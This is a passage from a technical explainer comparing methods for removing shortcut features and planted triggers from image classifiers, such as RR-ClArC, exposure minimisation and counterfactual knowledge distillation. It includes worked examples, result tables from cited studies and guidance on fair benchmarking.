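f(a) contains the class scores that the later layers compute from the activations, m contains one number per class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how the scores change when the activations change slightly. Its product with h measures the change for a small step in the trigger's direction, and squaring the product penalises increases and decreases equally.

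In the three-unit example, the gradient of the class score is (2, 1, −1). Its dot product with v is 2, so the penalty is 4λ. Training could reduce the penalty to zero by changing the gradient to (2, −1.5, −1), which keeps the weight on the first unit and cancels its contribution to the dot product with the second. Unlike projection, the method lets training determine how the network reorganises its features, while the ordinary loss protects accuracy.

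The numbers in m determine which classes the penalty covers. Setting all but one class's number to zero limits the correction to that class. If the numbers were all 1, an increase in one class's score could cancel a decrease in another's. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by choosing 1 or −1 at random for each class and image. On average, the penalty then equals the sum of the squared sensitivities of all classes.

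Right for the Right Reasons, or RRR, is an older method that applies a similar penalty to pixels:

L_total = L + λ Σ (M_i ∂s/∂x_i)²,

where s is the network's output for the class being corrected and M_i is 1 for pixels inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere. It needs no concept vector, but it does need a mask for every triggered image. If the trigger is a change in brightness, the mask covers the whole picture, and the penalty discourages the network from using the hand or lesion as well.

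Like TCAV, both penalties concern only small steps, so a low penalty cannot replace a test on triggered images.

### How well the methods work

Dreyer and colleagues compared the four methods using three of the triggers described earlier: raised brightness in the Bone Age X-rays, a hidden message in the ISIC skin photographs and a timestamp on ImageNet's tench images. They fine-tuned every VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 network for ten passes, including the uncorrected ones, so that extra training alone could not explain any improvement. They used covariance-based vectors from the last convolutional layer and chose λ using validation images.

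The last four columns show the share of the gap between clean and triggered accuracy that each method recovered.

| Network and data | Triggered accuracy before | After RR-ClArC | RR-ClArC | A-ClArC | P-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Bone Age | 49.8% | 77.7% | 96% | 66% | 95% | 0% |
| VGG-16, ISIC | 34.9% | 57.0% | 54% | 35% | 34% | 19% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 43.5% | 62.6% | 76% | 69% | 76% | 24% |
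| ResNet-18, Bone Age | 46.3% | 74.2% | 97% | 39% | 85% | 6% |
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 56.8% | 71.2% | 58% | 33% | 12% | 17% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 52.9% | 64.0% | 80% | 75% | 64% | 45% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 44.3% | 70.3% | 77% | 29% | −27% | 16% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC | 62.9% | 75.6% | 60% | 46% | −156% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 53.2% | 70.8% | 85% | 81% | 7% | 29% |

RR-ClArC was the best method or tied for best in every row. It was also the most consistent, although it recovered only slightly more than half of the gap on ISIC. On VGG-16, it had a small effect on clean accuracy, which did not change on Bone Age, fell from 76.2% to 74.3% on ISIC and fell from 68.7% to 68.5% on ImageNet. The largest loss was on EfficientNet-B0 with ISIC, where clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%.

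Part of its lead may come from tuning. Dreyer and colleagues tried about twenty values of λ for RR-ClArC and for RRR but report no similar search for the other two methods. The ImageNet results involve the relabelled images discussed earlier, so they do not show how well the methods work on a purely contaminated class.

RRR recovered almost nothing on the X-rays, as expected, because the mask covers the whole image. Its weak results on the timestamp are more surprising, because RRR is designed for local marks like this. It did much better on a natural trigger in CelebA, where shirt collars made the networks less likely to recognise blond hair. On images with collars, RRR raised VGG-16's accuracy from 82.8% to 91.2%, compared with 92.6% for RR-ClArC. RRR therefore seems to be a reasonable choice for some local triggers, though having a mask does not guarantee that it will work.

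The methods also differ in training time. For VGG-16, each pass through the data took about 20% longer with RR-ClArC than with standard training and 73% longer with RRR. On EfficientNet-B0, RRR took about 8.5 times as long as standard training on average. A-ClArC added practically no time, and P-ClArC requires no training.

The choice of vector can matter as much as the choice of method. Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC with five kinds of vector to networks trained on data in which only 1% of the melanoma images had a timestamp. For ResNet-18, the covariance-based vector raised triggered accuracy from 54% to 73%, while the four classifier-based vectors reached between 54% and 60%. But it reduced clean accuracy from 84% to 76%, while the others reduced it by at most two points. On the brightened X-rays, three of the classifier-based vectors reached 69%, 73% and 74%, compared with 67%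 for the covariance-based one. Better alignment usually helps, but developers need to compare triggered and clean accuracy for their own network.

Delzer and Bender (2026) also found that explanation-based methods, including RR-ClArC, generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. Their comparison used smaller data sets with examples in every group.

### When useful features share the trigger's direction

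In its worst result, on EfficientNet-B0 with ISIC, P-ClArC's projection reduced clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% and triggered accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%. On the same data, it lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, so the outcome depends heavily on how a network represents the trigger.

Projection is harmless only if all useful features are perpendicular to the trigger's direction. In the three-unit example, suppose a useful feature, such as an irregular border, raises the first unit by 2, and an untriggered image with this feature has activations (4, 1, 3). Projection changes them to (3.28, 0.04, 3). The first unit loses 36% of its increase, and the second falls almost to zero, although the image never had the trigger. In general, if the angle between a feature's direction and the trigger's is φ, projection removes a fraction cos²φ of the feature's strength along its own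 direction.

The reference point can make this worse because it is the average of untriggered images from the contaminated class, here melanoma. If the trigger's direction also helps to distinguish melanomas from moles, projection gives every mole the value of a typical melanoma along that direction. This may have happened on EfficientNet-B0, but the published accuracies are not enough to confirm it.

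Bareeva and colleagues looked for such overlap directly in *Reactive Model Correction*. In a ResNet-18 trained on skin photographs, the vector for bright reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for a diagnosis. In a bird classifier with a backdoor that flipped the label when a green box was present, the box's vector also responded to ordinary birds of the backdoor's target class. Projecting out that vector therefore pushed those birds towards the other class, and accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%.

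A trigger for one class can also be a legitimate feature of another. A timestamp should not indicate a tench, but digits are useful for recognising a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues found that P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced VGG-16's accuracy on classes related to timestamps. RR-ClArC avoided this loss when they applied its penalty only to the tench score.

### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues propose Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which applies the projection only when an image meets a chosen condition. The method first runs the image through the network normally. If the condition holds, it projects out the trigger and runs the later layers again. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer. They tested three conditions: the network predicts a class associated with the trigger, a separate classifier detects the trigger, or both. A classifier-based concept vector may be useful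 for such a detector because it is designed to separate images with and without the trigger.

When several triggers are present, their vectors form the columns of a matrix V, and the method removes them together:

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z).

The inverse prevents the method from subtracting the same component twice when vectors overlap. But the method removes another direction for each additional trigger, which increases the risk of damaging useful features. With ten background objects in the FunnyBirds data, permanent projection reduced VGG16's clean accuracy from 91.8% to 4.6%. Applying the correction only when the network predicted class 0, the contaminated class, kept clean accuracy at 91.8%.

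That result shows that the condition prevented damage, but not that the correction removed the shortcut. The special objects appear only with class 0, where they help the network give the right answer. Only a test that added the objects to birds from other classes could show whether the network still relied on them.

The skin photographs provide that kind of test because Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every test image. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on clean images and the second is accuracy on images with the reflection.

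| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Every image | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| Associated class predicted | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| Trigger detected | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Both | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

All three conditions avoided most of the damage to clean accuracy. Correcting by predicted class worked best on triggered images for two of the networks and gave the best compromise for VGG16. This makes sense because any image that a trigger causes to be assigned to the contaminated class automatically meets the condition. A detector can miss the trigger, and the low accuracy on VGG16 suggests that the detector often did.

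Conditional correction has the same weaknesses as projection whenever it is active. On EfficientNet-B0, using both conditions reduced accuracy on FunnyBirds images of class 0 birds with the special objects from 97.0% to 1.5%.

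## Removing the shortcut without trigger labels or triggered images

All the corrections in the previous section require someone to identify at least some of the triggered images, which is not always possible. A user who has only clean images and a network trained by someone else has no examples of the trigger, and can at best make the network less sensitive to anything the clean images do not contain. A developer may have the whole training set but not know which images carry a trigger or what it looks like. That developer can search for images on which the shortcut fails, or generate new ones.

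### A finished network and only clean images

Linhardt and colleagues developed Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM) for users who have looked at a network's heatmaps on clean images and found nothing wrong. The method preserves what the network uses to classify those images and weakens everything else. A unit that detects a corner mark barely activates on images without the mark, so weakening it should reduce accuracy only slightly.

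Take one weight, w_old, that connects a unit with activation a to the next layer. The new weight w should hardly change the unit's contribution on the clean images, but should otherwise be as small as possible. In simplified form, EGEM minimises

E[a²](w − w_old)² + λw²,

where E[a²] is the unit's average squared activation on the clean images and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Setting the derivative to zero gives

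w = w_old × E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ).

The factor is the same for all of a unit's outgoing weights, so the user can multiply the unit's activation by it. Convolutional layers get one factor per channel. The network needs no further training.

Suppose a layer has one unit for the shape of an 8 and one for the corner mark, and the score for class 8 is the shape activation plus twice the mark activation. In this invented example, E[a²] on clean images is 4 for the shape unit and 0.01 for the mark unit. With λ = 0.5, their factors are 0.89 and 0.02.

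| Image | Shape unit | Mark unit | Score for 8 before | Score for 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 without the mark | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 with the mark | 0.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

This works because each unit responds to only one feature. Suppose instead the shape moves both units together, so half of the clean images have activations near (1, 1) and half near (5, 5), while the trigger raises one unit by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Both units then have an E[a²] of about 13 and keep 96% of their activation, so the trigger also keeps 96% of its effect.

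A variant called PCA-EGEM handles this case by subtracting the average activations, expressing the result in principal components (the directions along which the clean images vary most), and applying the same formula to each component. In the example, the shape varies along (1, 1) with a mean square of 8, so the method keeps 94% of it. If the mean square along (1, −1) is only 0.01, the method keeps 2% of the trigger.

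The user cannot measure accuracy on triggered images, so choosing λ is partly guesswork. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that kept the loss of accuracy on held-out clean images within a fixed limit. They set this limit at 5% in their main experiments and recommend 1% to 5%.

### How well exposure minimisation works

They tested the method on the MNIST, ISIC and ImageNet triggers described earlier, using 700 correctly classified clean images per class and repeating some where there were too few. They then measured accuracy with the trigger on none of the test images and on all of them. For comparison, they fitted a new last layer to the same clean images, and separately fine-tuned the whole network on them.

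On MNIST, where the mark had reduced the original network's accuracy by about 30%, every method worked. Clean and triggered accuracy both ended within 4% of the original clean accuracy. Exposure minimisation left almost no gap between the two, but lost slightly more clean accuracy than the other methods. This loss came from the 5% allowance. With no allowance, PCA-EGEM would have removed the shortcut without losing any clean accuracy. Fine-tuning needed more than 200 images per digit to reach 90% accuracy on triggered images, while the other methods needed only 25.

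The effect of the coloured patches in ISIC was harder to remove, and no method removed it completely. PCA-EGEM preserved clean accuracy and was the only method to raise triggered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Fine-tuning improved clean accuracy but left triggered accuracy almost unchanged, as expected when the training images don't contain the patch. Its learning rate was also a thousand times smaller than in the original training, so stronger fine-tuning might have changed more.

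On ImageNet, PCA-EGEM was the most robust method for telling cartons from crates and from packets. Fine-tuning was better at telling cartons from envelopes, which Linhardt and colleagues attribute to their choice of pruning strength. For mountain bikes with the grey frame, no method improved accuracy on triggered images. The frame had little effect before correction, so pruning could lose more accuracy than it gained. Each test used only 100 photographs and their mirror images, so small differences between methods mean little.

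On the movie reviews mentioned earlier, PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on reviews with the added sentence from 50% to 88.8%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.4% to 90.1%. When Linhardt and colleagues replaced the MNIST corner mark with blur, a colour shift or a missing lower half, PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high, but plain EGEM, which does not use principal components, reduced it.

Unlike fine-tuning on a small set, pruning cannot teach a network a new shortcut, but it also removes useful features that are rare in the clean images. In a CelebA network pruned with 200 images per class, recall of blond hair rose for men and for people wearing neckties. It fell for people in hats and for blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and the network had probably relied on weaker clues. A user without triggered images has to accept a small, measurable loss in exchange for protection that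 may not be needed.

### Just Train Twice

With the training data at hand, a developer can use the network's own mistakes to find images that contradict the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple way to do this:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies. Call this the error set E.
3. Train a new network on all the images, counting each image in E several times.

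The new network minimises

λ_up Σ_E L + Σ_other L,

where L is the loss on one image and λ_up is the extra weight. Stopping early is essential, because a large network would eventually memorise every training image and leave E empty.

On the bird photographs, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the error set, which included 87.5% of all the training images of waterbirds on land. The extra weight therefore went largely to images that the shortcut leads the model to misclassify, and worst-group accuracy rose considerably.

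| Training method | Birds, worst group | Blond hair, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned for average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice (third row) needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used validation images with group labels to choose the stopping time and the extra weight. Without those labels, the method did worse than standard training that had been tuned with them. A validation set of 119 labelled bird images was enough, but accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists Just Train Twice among the methods that need group labels for validation.

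A single contaminated class poses a more basic problem, the same one that defeats Group DRO. If q is zero, the trigger never leads to a wrong answer in training, so the most useful errors that remain are untriggered images of class A. Suppose p is 70% and the first network misclassifies every untriggered image of the class. Counting those images ten times lowers the trigger's share of the class's total weight from 70% to

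0.7 / (0.7 + 10 × 0.3) = 19%.

This may weaken the shortcut, because the network has to rely more on content. But the trigger still predicts the class perfectly wherever it appears, and networks can learn a trigger at rates far below 19%. At p = 100% there are no untriggered images, and the error set contains only images that are hard for other reasons.

Zheng and colleagues' last-layer correction had a related problem. It hardly improved results on the birds when they built it from training images instead of held-out ones, because the network already classified most of the training images correctly.

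The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) does not rely on errors and works even after the network has memorised the training set. It blurs every training image and records whether the network's answer changes. It then retrains, giving the images whose answers changed the same total weight within each class as those whose answers did not. The blur removes fine detail but preserves coarse colour, so it would probably affect small text more than a large coloured patch. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and Ren, 2025) identifies spurious features from how images cluster, then trains a transformation that removes them. It reports worst-group accuracy more than 20% above standard training on image and text benchmarks. Neither result shows what happens when an entire group is missing.

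### Generating the missing images

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the images that the training set lacks. A counterfactual is a slightly altered image that makes the network change its answer. Bender, Anders and colleagues developed the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) after studying a detector for ovarian follicles in rats. Heatmaps showed that the detector was not using the cell layers that define a growing follicle, but they did not show what it used instead. In the counterfactuals, the follicles became larger or smaller, which suggested that the network was relying on size.

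One round of the method has four steps:

1. Take an image with label y and choose a different class.
2. Alter the image until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another model, whether the real content now belongs to the new class.
4. If it does not, add the altered image to the training data with its old label y. Then retrain.

When a network treats a corner mark as a sign of an 8, the easiest way to change its prediction from 3 to 8 may be to add the mark. The teacher still labels the marked image a 3, and the network trains on it with that label. This has the same effect as pasting the trigger onto other classes, but nobody has to know what the trigger is. If the altered image really looks like an 8, the teacher accepts the change. The 2023 version of the method added such images with the new label, while later versions discard them.

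The alteration in the second step needs a generative model, because following the network's gradient in pixel space often produces changes too faint to see, so a teacher can learn nothing from them. In 2023, Bender and colleagues searched among the images that a generative model could produce until the network was 80% confident in the new class. If they had stopped at the decision boundary, adding the resulting images to the training data would have barely shifted that boundary.

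### Correction at full contamination

If every 8 has the mark and no other digit does, the training data cannot determine whether the mark or the shape defines the class, even if the existing images are weighted or selected differently. CFKD can resolve this because its search can produce an unmarked 8 or a marked 3, and the teacher supplies the information about which feature defines the class.

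The generative model must be able to separate the mark from the shape, even though the two always appear together in its training data. If it changes both, the teacher will rightly accept the result and the shortcut will go undetected.

In their 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues selected 16,000 CelebA photographs, half of them of people with blond hair, and tied hair colour to the opacity of a copyright tag, a brightness shift or a colour shift. At the strongest contamination, the trigger matched the label in every image, and accuracy on a balanced test set fell to as low as 50%, which is chance. CFKD improved accuracy substantially for all three triggers and brought it closer to the 91% of a network trained on balanced data. The method used 500 starting images per round, for up to five rounds, or twelve at the strongest contamination.

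Ordinary validation accuracy was misleading because it was highest when the network relied on the trigger. Bender and colleagues instead chose the final network by "feedback accuracy", the share of a network's counterfactuals on validation images that the teacher accepted as real changes. This measure rose and fell with accuracy on the balanced test set.

### Results across contamination levels

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared CFKD with other corrections on five two-class tasks. The first four data sets each had 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between trigger and class. With classes of equal size and symmetric contamination, this correlation means p = 98% and q = 2%. The fifth, Follicles, kept its natural correlation with size. The table gives average group accuracy.

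| Task and trigger | Uncorrected | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles, size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on every task except Camelyon17. The researchers think it was at a disadvantage because the other corrections received perfect group labels. But in most experiments its teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. That data is also privileged information, and a developer who had it could train on it directly.

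They then varied the correlation on the Square and Smiling tasks. As it increased, the accuracy of the uncorrected network, DFR and RR-ClArC dropped sharply. CFKD's accuracy stayed very stable on Square and fairly stable on Smiling. CFKD still worked at a correlation of 1, where p is 100% and q is zero, while DFR and RR-ClArC could not run.

CFKD also improved accuracy at a correlation of zero, where there was no planted shortcut to remove. Bender and colleagues conclude that the teacher must also have passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. Some of the improvement at high correlations may have the same source, so the gain there cannot be attributed entirely to removing the trigger.

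Two controls help show where the gain comes from. New images from a diffusion model without a teacher raised accuracy to only 54.9% on Square and 63.1% on Smiling, and did not change it on the other three tasks. A teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the Square network's accuracy to chance. On the same task, with a weaker correlation of 0.6, a human teacher and a teacher that used a mask of the relevant region both improved the network, though less than the oracle did.

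Delzer and Bender also found CFKD the most consistently effective method in their 2026 comparison, though Bender is CFKD's lead author. Overlapping teams ran all the CFKD experiments described here, and the quantitative ones used two classes. With ten classes and a randomly chosen target, only one in nine attempts on images from other classes would target the contaminated class, so exposing its trigger would probably take many more counterfactuals.

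### What the method costs

CFKD depends heavily on its image generator. The 2025 experiments used SCE, a diffusion-based method designed to make small and varied changes. Three alternative generators gave accuracy on Camelyon17 no better than without correction, and two of them also brought no improvement on Square. One of those two, ACE, nearly matched SCE on Smiling, so success on one data set doesn't reliably predict success on another.

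SCE is also slow. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, generating 1,000 takes about 14 hours, plus the time to train the generator.

The teacher's time can also be expensive, especially if the task requires a pathologist. Twelve rounds of 500 images require up to 6,000 judgements. In 2023, Bender and colleagues reduced this work by plotting similar counterfactuals close together, so a person could reject a whole cluster at once. In their test with a fully correlated brightness shift, this worked about as well as individual judgements. Subtle triggers remain a problem because a person cannot judge a change too faint to notice.

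The 2026 paper introduces a faster generator, DiDAE. It uses a pretrained network to turn an image into a vector, and a dictionary of directions in the vector space, each of which ideally represents one visual concept. DiDAE moves the vector along one direction, as far as the validation images extend, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result. It needs no step-by-step search and produces 47.8 counterfactuals per second on Square and 14.3 on CelebA, but only 0.35 on Camelyon17. The next table shows what share of the remaining error in average group accuracy one round of CFKD removed with each generator.

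| Data set | Images in which trigger and label agree | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98% | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 98% | 23.4% | 35.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 100% | 22.2% | 35.0% |

The Camelyon17 comparison is uncertain because the DiDAE figure varied by about ten points between runs and SCE had only one run. Still, both generators helped on real medical images at full contamination.

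A teacher can also judge each DiDAE direction once instead of judging every image. This did not reduce the share of error removed on Square, but on CelebA the share fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because the directions there mix several features.

### Other tests with planted triggers

Bender and colleagues also used DiDAE to look for a shortcut they had planted in ImageNet photographs of fireboats and lifeboats. They filtered the training images to tie the class to a water jet, then ranked thousands of dictionary directions by how often a change along each one flipped the classifier's answer. The water jet ranked first. After one of the researchers marked it and two other directions as spurious, a round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was on images without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. The search can only find triggers that the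 dictionary represents, and these public dictionaries come from ordinary photographs, so they might have no direction for an unusual scanner artifact.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) instead removes a planted watermark from the training images and retrains. The new network came close to one trained on clean data. However, the experiment used a perfect mask of the watermark in place of human oversight, so it tested removing a trigger but not discovering an unknown one.

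Researchers have also trained on counterfactuals without a teacher. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) label each counterfactual with the wrong class it was made to produce, the opposite of what CFKD does with a rejected image. They report that the resulting classifiers recognise ordinary images well and rely much less on spurious features. This is surprising because the label agrees with the shortcut whenever the alteration only adds a trigger. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) keeps the distinction between true and false counterfactuals and applies it to data with classes of very unequal size, where several unknown shortcuts may arise at once.

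A network can still encode the trigger after a correction improves its accuracy. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) examined networks after several unlearning methods, some of which had improved worst-group accuracy. Simple classifiers could generally still predict the spurious attribute from the last hidden layer. The network's own final layer may ignore that information, but later fitting a new one to contaminated data could restore the shortcut.

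## Running and judging a comparison of mitigation methods

The results quoted so far come from different networks, triggers and data sets, and some methods had information that others lacked. Comparing figures across papers therefore shows little about which method is better. A tester who has to choose needs to run the candidates under the same conditions.

### Setting up the comparison

Before correcting anything, the tester should confirm that the starting network relies on the trigger, using the attack success rate and the comparison networks described earlier. If the images may contain several triggers, the tester should also measure changes in the class score. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) planted eight triggers in photographs of cats and dogs. Changing one trigger rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still favored the same answer. A test that counted changed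 answers found no shortcut in three of five runs, while a test based on the score found all eight.

Every method should correct a copy of the same network, because a method that starts from a network only mildly affected by the shortcut will look better than it is. Methods that normally train from scratch, such as Group DRO, may perform worse under this rule, and a second run from random weights shows how much worse.

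The tester also has to record what each method may use, such as trigger labels, masks, extra clean images or a person's judgement, including any information used to choose settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several methods that need no group labels for training, but the researchers picked the best version of every method by its worst-group accuracy. This treats the methods equally, though a developer without group labels could not choose a version this way.

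How much group labels matter depends on the validation images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with group labels and 89.3% without them on the bird photographs, where the validation images resembled the test images. In a contaminated validation set, the shortcut still predicts the class, so choosing networks by ordinary accuracy can favour the worst ones.

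No method should be tuned on the triggered test set. If the comparison allows a method to use knowledge of the trigger, the tester can tune it on validation images with the trigger pasted on. Small validation sets remain a problem. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which deals with learning across many groups, found that tuning for the worst group was unreliable with 260 training points, and that tuning for the overall loss often worked better. On contaminated data, tuning for the overall loss can backfire because it rewards the shortcut. A short, fixed list of settings reduces the risk of choosing one that scored well by chance. *SpurCon* (2026), which presents a method for medical images, compared 15 preset configurations and favored those with high worst-group accuracy that stayed stable across random seeds.

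A reasonable comparison uses five starting networks at each of three contamination rates, such as 10%, 40% and 70%. Applying five methods and two controls to each network takes 105 corrections, which is manageable for small networks. The tester should compare methods within each starting network before averaging, so that differences between the networks cancel out.

The write-up should report the loss in clean accuracy beside the gain in triggered accuracy. If a correction loses c points on clean images and gains g points on triggered ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of triggered images in actual use exceeds

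c / (c + g).

In the hidden-message experiment of Dreyer and colleagues, RR-ClArC lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 1.9 points on images without the trigger and raised it by 22.1 points on images with it, so the method improves overall accuracy once more than about 8% of images carry the trigger. For EfficientNet-B0, the loss was 5.5 points and the gain 12.7, which raises the break-even share to 30%. This calculation counts all errors equally. A clinic more concerned about missed melanomas than false alarms would need to give missed melanomas more weight.

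### Two controls

The first control is plain fine-tuning. The tester trains the uncorrected network further, with the ordinary loss, on the same images and for the same time as the method under test. Any improvement that also appears in this network did not come from the correction.

The second control removes a random direction from the activations instead of the trigger's direction. This shows whether the choice of direction matters, but a purely random direction is too easy to beat. In a layer with 512 channels, it captures on average 1/512 of any feature's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A harder control randomly splits the untriggered images of one class into two halves and removes the direction given by the difference between their average activations. That direction follows the natural variation of the images, so removing it can do damage. The trigger's direction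 should beat the directions from nearly all of, say, 20 such splits.

Alavi ran into the same difficulty when testing which image edits affect a network. Some were placebo edits, which apply the same operation as a real edit but leave the suspected feature unchanged, for example by replacing one land background with another. Compared with generic harmless edits, 10 of 30 placebo edits appeared to reveal a shortcut. These false alarms disappeared when Alavi used placebos as the standard of comparison.

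### Five methods on nine small data sets

Delzer and Bender followed several of these rules in their 2026 study. For each data set, all five methods corrected the same ResNet-18. Each set except Follicles had 1,000 images, with eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They chose these small numbers because medical data are often this limited.

Each cell of the table gives average group accuracy, then worst group accuracy, in percent. These results use the true group labels. The value of p is 98% in the symmetric sets and 50% in the asymmetric ones.

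| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
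| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
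| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. Across all nine, it raised this average by 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. Its lead over RR-ClArC is smaller in worst-group accuracy, which averages 63.4% for CFKD and 60.5% for RR-ClArC across the nine cases.

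On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender inspected CFKD's altered images and found them plausible, so they could not explain the failure. A hospital might also be unable to explain such a failure, since judging the images takes a pathologist.

### How far to trust the ranking

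The methods shared a starting network, but they differed in what they knew and in how many settings the researchers tried.

| Method | Knowledge of the trigger | Outside help | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels | None | One fixed setting |
| Group DRO | Group labels | None | Five strengths of weight penalty |
| P-ClArC | Group labels | None | Layer, class and type of vector |
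| RR-ClArC | Group labels | None | As P-ClArC, plus the penalty's form and a strength from 0.1 to 10 million |
| CFKD | None | Teacher network trained on balanced data | Mostly defaults |

Delzer and Bender chose the final version of each of the first four methods by average group accuracy on the validation images. In a symmetric set, each of the two rare groups has only two validation images. Classifying one rare image correctly rather than incorrectly raises the average by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for one of the 98 images in a common group, so the choice depends almost entirely on the four rare images.

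The more settings a search tries, the more likely a poor one is to win by luck. Suppose a poor correction classifies 30% of new images from each rare group correctly. It has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of getting all four validation images right. Among 200 equally poor settings with independent results, there is about an 80% chance that at least one does so. Similar settings tend to give similar results, so the real risk is lower, but Delzer and Bender did see misleading validation results. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best at the sixth layer on test images but at the first on validation images. On Follicles, just switching to a covariance-based vector would have raised P-ClArC's average from 76.6% to 81.1%.

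CFKD avoided this problem because its teacher judged the images used for selection. Delzer and Bender treat this teacher as a stand-in for a human expert, which is reasonable for smiles and less certain for tumours. The comparison would be easier to judge if it listed the teacher's test accuracy as a ceiling, or if it used a human teacher on one of the medical sets.

The test was unusually hard for DFR. Its developers recommend using held-out images, but Delzer and Bender held none out, so that every method would have the same data. DFR instead retrained the last layer on 32 training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, it came second.

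A lack of informative images is a more likely reason for DFR's 52.1% than retraining only the last layer. The researchers also suspect that changing only the last layer is not enough for simple triggers such as background brightness. But CFKD also retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, so the features that reached that layer must have contained the core feature.

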